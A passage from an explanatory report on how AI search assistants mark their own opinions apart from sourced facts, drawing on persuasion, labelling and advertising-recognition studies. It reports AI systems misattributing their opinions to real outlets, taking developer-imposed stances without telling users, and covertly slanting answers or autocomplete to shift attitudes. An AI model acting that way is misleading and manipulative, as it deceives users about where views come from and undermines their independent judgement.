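An assistant can also attribute an opinion to the wrong source, as ChatGPT did when it credited its own criticism of Trump's tariffs to RTBF. Such a mistake could mislead readers more than an unattributed opinion, because it lends the assistant's words the reputation of a real organisation. Even accurate attribution favours groups with websites, such as Clear Streets, over people who may not publish their views online, such as a market trader who objects to the ban.

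### Giving a marked opinion

A marked opinion gives the reader a direct answer and shows that the assistant is responsible for it. In July 2025, xAI moved Grok towards this policy by instructing it that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This instruction specifies where Grok's opinions should come from but doesn't require it to label them for readers.

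OpenAI's models may take a side when someone asks them to, but it is unclear what counts as asking. "Should my city ban cars from its centre?" could be a request for a verdict or for information. The question about taxing the wealthy has the same form, and OpenAI's sample reply gives no verdict, so the word "should" apparently wasn't enough in 2025. A user who wants a verdict may have to insist on one. In another example, a user insists, and the assistant flips an imaginary coin that lands on "YES", which makes it clear that no reasoning lies behind the choice. The Spec also required the assistant to remind such users that its answer might not reflect its developer's view, but the coin-flip reply contains no reminder.

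When an assistant says "my own view", readers may not know who chose that view. OpenAI let companies that build products on its models tell the models what stance to take. In one example, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the assistant then argues against it without mentioning the instruction. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the change. It set a stricter rule for ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. But on another company's website, a reader could correctly attribute an opinion to the assistant and still not know that the company had chosen it.

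A developer can also change an assistant's views quickly. When Grok began to promote "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative policy plan, Fortune linked the shift to new instructions xAI had introduced that week. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, explained that changing these instructions can alter a system's behaviour without a full update. Marking an opinion as Grok's would not tell readers that Grok might have answered differently a week earlier.

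### Whether the models follow the rules

Published rules are only partial evidence of what users see. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec. xAI's public record of its instructions has also been incomplete. When the company explained why Grok had posted antisemitic content in July 2025, it quoted an instruction that Willison could not find in its published prompt history.

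*SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models followed their developers' published rules. On average, GPT-4.1 complied with OpenAI's rules 79% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's 84% of the time. OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on rules about regulated advice, such as medical or financial. For the main scores, each company's own model judged the answers, so the audit could have missed blind spots shared by the answering model and the judge. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old, and the audit wasn't designed to test opinions in search answers.

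### Evidence on hedges and tone

Researchers have more often tested phrases that express doubt than phrases that mark an opinion. In the best-known experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. They seem to have been more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some.

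Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, and these could have been due to chance. This doesn't show that hedges with "I" work better, because the difference between the two effects may be small. If the difference is real, a persona's "I" could make a search assistant's doubts easier to notice, which would count against the idea that a persona always adds authority.

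*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when an AI introduced it with different phrases.

| Phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's..." | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's..." | 4% |
| "I would answer it's..." | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's..." | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's..." | 92% |
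| "With high certainty it's..." | 92% |

In these figures, people relied on first-person wording no more often than on impersonal wording. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" as rarely as on its impersonal equivalent, and on "I'm completely sure" no more often than on "With high certainty". But "maybe" appears in both of the doubtful phrases and may account for most of their effect.

"I would answer it's" is the closest of these phrases to a marked opinion, because it presents the answer as the speaker's without expressing doubt. People relied on it far more than on an openly doubtful answer, which suggests that "in my view" might do little to make readers cautious unless the assistant also explains why it could be wrong. But the evidence is thin. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few, chance could easily explain a difference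 between 68% and 84%, but not one between 4% and 68%. The phrases also introduced answers to questions of fact, where "I would answer" may sound like a mild claim to knowledge.

Tone seems to affect trust more than a general disclaimer does. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (2024), Metzger and colleagues tested a mock-up assistant. Telling people in advance that it might give faulty information did not change their trust, but an authoritative style raised it. People who trusted the assistant more also had more positive attitudes towards the subject of the conversation afterwards. The German sunscreen researchers similarly found that a warning about a chatbot's data had no clear effect on trust. An "AI can make mistakes" label may therefore do little to offset a confident "I'd go ahead with a ban" further down.

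Later work suggests that a chatbot's language can affect how much people trust it without directly changing what they do. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment in which 360 people talked to a chatbot about giving to charity. The researchers varied whether its language was optimistic or pessimistic, how much authority it conveyed and how it reasoned. People found pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, and rational ones more competent. But the chatbot's overall personality did not directly change donation decisions. It was indirectly linked to them through people's perceptions and emotions, though these links are harder to interpret because participants' feelings about the chatbot may have had other causes.

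None of these experiments compared the four policies or measured where readers thought an opinion came from. They show that readers respond to expressions of doubt and confidence, which suggests that marking opinions in words could work, but not that readers notice when an assistant moves from reporting to judging.

### Does withholding an opinion withhold its influence?

The case for withholding opinions rests on scale, because one search assistant may answer a question about car bans for millions of people, while a newspaper columnist competes with other columnists. OpenAI argued that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy, and that the goal of an assistant "is to assist humanity, not to shape it". The experiments on unfamiliar politicians partly support this concern, since people who knew almost nothing about the candidates were easy to sway.

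An answer can push readers in one direction without stating an opinion. The one-sided summaries about raw milk and fluoride contained no recommendations but still shifted attitudes. If an assistant lists four benefits and one drawback of a car ban and then declines to recommend it, the refusal may even make the list look impartial. OpenAI's own definition of steering covers this kind of influence, but a rule against selective emphasis is much harder to enforce than a rule against saying "I'd go ahead", because an auditor can search for that phrase but has to know what a fair list would contain to notice a missing drawback.

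Supporters of open opinions can reply that readers who know the assistant's view can tell which way its answer might be slanted. A person who reads "I'd go ahead with a ban" has reason to ask whether the answer left out arguments against it. But the opinion may also persuade people who would not have reached that conclusion from the facts alone.

Whether openness reduces influence depends on how much readers discount. Suppose that a slanted selection of facts moves them by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and that adding a recommendation would raise this to 0.5 if they took it at face value. If marking the recommendation leads them to discount the whole answer by a share d, the shift becomes

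0.5 × (1 − d)

This is smaller than 0.3 only if d is greater than 0.4, so the open version influences readers less than the silent one only if they discount the answer by more than 40%. Nobody appears to have measured this discount for search answers.

Existing evidence suggests that whether readers notice an assistant's opinion depends on what they already think. In Sharma's experiment, people noticed an assistant's bias mainly when it disagreed with them. Explicitly marking an opinion might therefore be most helpful to readers who share it, because they have the least reason to look for one. They may also be the least inclined to discount it.

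The eight-week study of a chatbot with a hidden agenda can't settle the dispute either, because the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. A fair comparison would give both groups the same facts and the assistant the same chance to argue in each, and vary only whether it stated its conclusion.

Naming a source or marking an opinion should reduce mistakes about where a view came from, but it doesn't stop a reader who trusts Google from following the assistant's "own view" for that reason. For a contested public question, attributing each view to a named person or group and linking to the source probably serves readers best, since they can check both the claim and who made it. A marked opinion seems more useful for choosing a laptop, where people want a decision and there are no organised sides to quote.

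Even then, a phrase like "in my view" doesn't show where the opinion ends. If an assistant writes "In my view, cleaner air matters more. Shops nearby would gain customers", a reader can't tell whether the second sentence is also opinion or a report of what the assistant found. Repeating the phrase in every sentence would be tedious, and a visual boundary might work better.

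## Layouts, labels and warnings that separate opinion from sources

A visual boundary would have to show where an assistant's opinion starts and stops, because the phrase "in my view" can't. Search engines have had to draw a similar boundary between advertisements and ordinary results for more than twenty years, and many users still miss it.

### What advertising labels achieved

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first advised search engines on distinguishing advertising from search results in 2002. The FTC (2013) updated that advice in a letter, telling search companies to distinguish advertising "clearly and prominently". According to the campaign group Truth in Advertising, the FTC recommended prominent shading, a clear border and explicit text labels. When it announced the letter, the FTC added that advertising should be distinguishable whatever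 form search took in future, and mentioned voice assistants. That principle seems to cover an advertisement inside an AI answer, but not an opinion that nobody paid for.

FTC staff also tested whether clearer labels help people recognise advertising, in an experiment reported in *An Exploration of Consumers’ Advertising Recognition in the Contexts of Search Engines* (2017). In it, 48 people looked at search pages and at media sites with advertisements that resembled articles. Each person saw some pages in their original form and others with clearer labels. The moderator asked about advertising only at the end, to avoid giving away the purpose, and coders judged from people's comments whether they had recognised each advertisement. Average recognition was about 47% with the original labels and 68% with the clearer ones.

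For search advertisements, about three quarters of the gain came from cases that the coders would otherwise have marked as unclear. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect people talking about the advertisements more, and not the correction of a mistake. The researchers also changed several things at once on each page, and only 24 people saw each version, so the results for single designs are only suggestive. But a few of them bear directly on search assistants:

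- People recognised advertisements in a separate right-hand column relatively well even before the changes.
- They often missed labels in the top right-hand corner of a page or box.
- Of the eight people who missed a car advertisement with an improved label, seven didn't appear to have looked at the label, which was above the picture and not next to the headline.
- On the *Chicago Tribune*'s site, most of those who missed an advertisement for a hair salon had looked at its "Paid Post" label.

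The salon advertisement is the example most relevant to borrowed authority. The FTC's staff thought the label might have been too unclear to overcome a strong impression that the newspaper was the source. A label on a search assistant's opinion would have a similar problem if readers see Google's name and assume everything below it came from a search.

Larger surveys suggest that many people still don't recognize online advertising. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, showed people a Google search with sponsored links at the top. According to its *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), 51% of search engine users identified the sponsored links. The figure was 59% among people over 65 and 37% among those aged 16 to 24. Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest look at the UK’s media lives* adds that adults have not become better at spotting online advertising over the long term.

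People are much more confident than these results justify. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that in the next survey, of 7,533 adults in late 2025, 81% were confident they could recognise advertising. *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026) reports that only 52% identified paid search results when tested, though it also gives that figure for young users alone.

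Search companies earn money when people click advertisements, so they have a reason to keep the labels on them faint. They may have less reason to hide that an opinion is the assistant's own. However, search engines record which links are paid for, but an assistant has no such record of which sentences are its own.

### What opinion labels in news suggest

Newspapers have long put the word "Opinion" above columns, but readers can miss such labels. In *Story Labels Alone Don't Increase Trust*, a study by the Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas, nearly half of the participants didn't notice whether a news story had a label. Without labels, readers often have trouble telling factual claims from opinions. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, US adults sorted ten short statements into the two categories. Only 26% classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% did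 so for all five opinions.

Opinion is easier to label in a newspaper than in a search assistant's answer, because one label covers a whole article by a named columnist and the reader needs to notice it only once. The car-ban answer moves from a traffic count to a forecast to a recommendation within five sentences, so one label at the top would be wrong for most of them.

### Citations tied to single sentences

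The most common way to separate sourced claims from the rest of an answer is to put a link or number at the end of each sourced sentence. All nine AI systems that Ouyang and Narechania examined put references inside the text. Six also used a sidebar, and five also used a footer.

This layout works if readers notice which sentences have no link and understand why, but they may do neither. A missing link could mean that the sentence is the assistant's opinion, that the previous link covers it too, or that the system failed to find a page. A link at the end of a long sentence may also support only half of it, as in *CiteEval*'s example about network hubs and switches.

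Few people examine the links closely enough to work this out. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to use the nine systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. Even then, the students pointed at or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small to rank the systems reliably, but the low rates match those in larger studies.

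Sentence-level links are still worth having because other designs depend on them. For example, a system can't shade the sentences that no page supports unless it tracks which page supports which sentence.

### Shading text that has no source

Shading marks the assistant's own sentences, so the reader doesn't have to notice that something is missing. In the car-ban answer, the forecast, the judgement and the recommendation could all have a grey background. As of late 2026, no major search assistant appears to shade its opinions. The most similar feature is one Google added to its Bard chatbot (now Gemini) in 2023, which highlights sentences according to what Google finds on the web. Li and Aral found that a version of this highlighting lowered trust in AI answers.

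That result may not carry over, because the highlighting was meant for doubtful facts. The opinion "Cleaner air matters more than longer journeys" has no source in the answer, but it isn't doubtful in the way a wrong date is. If one colour marks both, readers may dismiss a reasonable judgement as an error or treat an unsupported figure as a matter of taste. Two colours would solve that problem but need a key, which many people won't read.

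The FTC's staff followed some general principles that would apply here, such as making the shading contrast strongly with the page and adding a second cue for people who can't see the colour. On Bing's pages, most participants recognised the top advertisements once they had darker shading and a larger label. Overall, participants spent less time looking at advertisements with the improved labels, so such changes don't necessarily draw people towards the marked text.

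### A separate panel

With a separate panel, the main column would contain only sourced statements, and the assistant's recommendation would appear in a box beside or below it. Copilot's sidebar in Edge already separates the assistant from the user's open page, but the assistant's opinions and sourced statements still share one column of text inside the sidebar.

The FTC's example of right-hand advertisements is the best evidence that people can recognize something as different from its position alone. However, people who have learned to ignore that part of the page might also ignore the panel. That would prevent confusion, but people who wanted the advice would miss it.

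A panel can also make an opinion more prominent. The box in Epstein's answer-bot experiments shifted votes even though it was visibly separate from the search results. A box at the top headed "Verdict" could easily look like the conclusion of the search. Placing the panel below the sources and keeping it closed until readers open it should reduce this risk, though nobody appears to have tested that.

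A separate panel for opinions also does not correct a slanted choice of facts in the main column. The word "comparable" would still be in a sentence with a link.

### An "opinion" label

A short label is simpler than a panel and works on a small screen. But "Opinion" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the assistant is reporting somebody else's view. "Assistant's view, not stated on any linked page" is longer but makes clear whose view it is and that no linked page states it. The FTC's results suggest putting the label above or to the left of the first words it covers and using the same wording every time.

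A label might give the opinion more weight with some readers. Someone who would have skimmed past "I'd go ahead with a ban" may stop to read it under a heading, and newspapers use the word "Opinion" to introduce columnists they consider worth reading. So a test of labels would have to measure whether readers agree with the opinion as well as whether they can identify its source.

### A button that opens ordinary results

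The simplest way to let people check an opinion is to give them a button that quickly takes them from the answer to ordinary web results, as Google's "Web" filter does. Many people in Yazan's quiz looked at ordinary web pages, so people may well use such a button, at least when the question is difficult and they get a small reward for answering it correctly.

Ordinary search results may show who supports a car ban, but they won't settle whether it is a good idea. The order of the results can also be slanted. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) set out to counteract this slant in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*.

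In one study, 3,600 people, mostly Americans, had up to 15 minutes to research the 2015 contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband to be British prime minister. Everyone could read the same 30 pages, but some people saw the 15 pages that favoured one candidate first, while others saw a list that alternated between the two. The alternating list was the only version that eliminated the effect of the ordering.

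That result is close to true by definition, because a list that favours nobody gives voters no slant to follow. It is still useful for design. The button could open results that alternate between pages for and against a car ban, so a reader who opens only the first two sees both sides. Someone would have to decide which side each page is on (the researchers used four human raters). Equal space would also mislead people on questions where nearly all the evidence points one way.

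### Warnings that describe the slant

Epstein and colleagues added alerts to the search pages that two thirds of the participants saw. Some saw a banner stating that the results favoured a named candidate. Others saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate it favoured.

| Alert | Growth in support for the favoured candidate | Net number changing sides, out of 100 evenly split voters | Participants who mentioned bias afterwards |
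|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | about 20 | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | about 11 | 21.5% |
| Banner and a mark on each result | 13.8% | about 7 | 23.4% |

The marks on individual results seem to have helped more by making the other candidate's results easy to find than by raising suspicion. Participants could see the list switch to the other candidate at the 16th result, and both clicks and reading time rose there. The marks hardly changed how many people mentioned bias. But that measure misses people who noticed the bias without mentioning it, so other explanations are possible.

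The researchers had created the slant that these alerts warned about, so they knew its direction and had no reason to hide it. A search company would have to detect the slant in its own assistant's answer and then tell users about it, despite having a reason not to.

Warnings were much less effective in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Its 2,582 participants wrote short essays, some with an autocomplete tool that secretly favoured one side. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the tool moved attitudes on standardised testing by an average of nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment. That average includes the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the tool's suggestions.

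In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Mor Naaman and colleagues had recorded the participants' views weeks earlier. They warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others right after it, but neither measure reduced the shift in their views.

Several differences could explain why alerts helped in one study and not the other. Epstein's alerts stayed on the screen beside the slanted material, while the warnings about autocomplete came before or after people used it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the autocomplete study, has suggested that people may need a warning in the moment. Epstein's participants could also act on the alert by opening a page on the other side, whereas the autocomplete participants had no opposing suggestions and were putting arguments into their own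 words. Autocomplete may also be harder to resist than an answer on a page, since in the first autocomplete experiment it shifted attitudes more than a plain list of the same arguments did.

### General warnings and AI labels

The warning "AI can make mistakes" is easy to add to every answer, but it doesn't identify doubtful sentences or distinguish errors from opinions, so readers have to do both themselves. A similar note had little effect in the German sunscreen study. Epstein and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on vaccination searches, in which general warnings about misleading information had little to no effect on knowledge or attitudes unless they came with clear factual information.

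Labels that name AI as the author don't seem to reduce persuasion much either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed each of 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

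The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label, with a margin of error from 1.73 points lower to 1.96 points higher. The label could therefore have removed at most about 18% of the average effect (1.73 ÷ 9.74). Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% accepted that an AI was the author, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Older participants, however, responded less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.

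Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which few people had firm views, to give the labels a good chance of making a difference. But they also called the AI an "expert", which may have offset some distrust. The more important limitation for a search assistant is that users generally know an AI wrote the answer. They may not know which parts of it came from a page, and an authorship label doesn't show that.

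### Sorting the sentences

Shading, panels and opinion labels all require the system to sort its own sentences into sourced statements, inferences and opinions. It could do this in three steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims.
2. Check each claim against the text of the page cited for it.
3. Sort the claims that no page supports into those that evidence could prove wrong (inferences) and those that depend on values (opinions).

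The second step is feasible for facts, as the spring audit of AI Overviews showed. Opinion is harder because a single adjective can express it. Epstein and colleagues cite a study in which people trained to spot biased language were right less than 60% of the time. If people disagree about whether "modest" neutrally describes a 20% fall in pollution, a program has no agreed answer to learn from.

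Even a system that correctly classified 90% of sourced sentences and 90% of the assistant's own would make many visible mistakes. In a set of answers with 850 sourced sentences and 150 of the assistant's own, it would label 85 sourced sentences as opinion and 15 of the assistant's own as sourced.

| | Shaded as the assistant's own | Left unshaded |
|---|---|---|
| 850 sourced sentences | 85 | 765 |
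| 150 of the assistant's own | 135 | 15 |

About 39% of the shaded sentences would have a source (85 ÷ 220), and readers who discovered this might stop paying attention to the shading. Only 2% of the unshaded sentences would be the assistant's own (15 ÷ 780), compared with 15% of all sentences before the shading was added, but readers might now trust all the unshaded text.

The 15 missed sentences are unlikely to be a random sample. A classifier will easily catch "I'd go ahead with a ban", which readers can also recognise as an opinion. It is more likely to miss a forecast that reads like a fact, so it may fail to label the opinions that readers have trouble spotting themselves.

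Warnings and source labels may give readers false assurance. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning. Seymour and colleagues cite work in which explanations increased trust in conversational AI even when the explanations were wrong. A mistaken label such as "from the council's website" could also increase trust in a wrong answer.

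A system could avoid part of the problem by quoting pages word for word. A simple text comparison can confirm that a quotation matches its source, so readers could trust the quotation marks. Answers would be less fluent, though, and the choice of quotations could still slant them.

### The car-ban answer redesigned

The layout below combines several of these designs. Like the original answer, its facts, organisations and links are invented.

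| Part of the page, from top to bottom | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| "From the linked pages" | "About 40,000 cars enter the centre on a weekday." (council) "Another city closed its centre to cars, and nitrogen dioxide there fell by a fifth." (newspaper) "In a third city, traffic moved to the ring road." (transport report) |
| "Who wants what" | "Clear Streets wants a ban that starts around the market. The Market Traders' Association opposes any ban." (link to each) |
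| Shaded box: "Assistant's estimate, not stated on any linked page" | "If your city resembles the second one, a ban might improve its air by a similar amount. No page compares the two." |
| Closed panel: "Assistant's view, not stated on any linked page" | When opened: "I'd go ahead with a ban, starting around the market, because I give cleaner air more weight than drivers' time." |
| Button: "Pages for and against a ban" | Ordinary results that alternate between the two sides |

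Two of the changes are unrelated to layout and fix problems that no label would have revealed. The sentence about the newspaper's findings no longer has the word "comparable", and the answer now includes the report on displaced traffic that the original left out.

Experiments in other settings support parts of this design. Separate columns and clear labels seem to help people recognise advertisements, and alternating results prevented a slanted ranking from shifting votes. The shaded estimate lacks comparable evidence, because the published tests of highlighting used it to mark doubtful facts. No one appears to have tested whether readers would open the closed panel, or whether choosing to open it would make them value the opinion more. The panel's position might also matter, because a reader who has just seen three sourced facts and two named campaigns could mistake the assistant's view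 for a summary of the evidence, despite its label.

Testing the whole page would mean comparing it with an ordinary paragraph that contains the same sentences. The test could also follow the FTC's researchers, who let people talk about the pages before asking them directly about advertising. They checked understanding separately from eye movements, since the time people spent looking at an advertisement didn't show whether they had recognised it as one. Clicks on the panel would be just as ambiguous, because a person might open it out of curiosity, agree with the recommendation and still believe that it came from the council.
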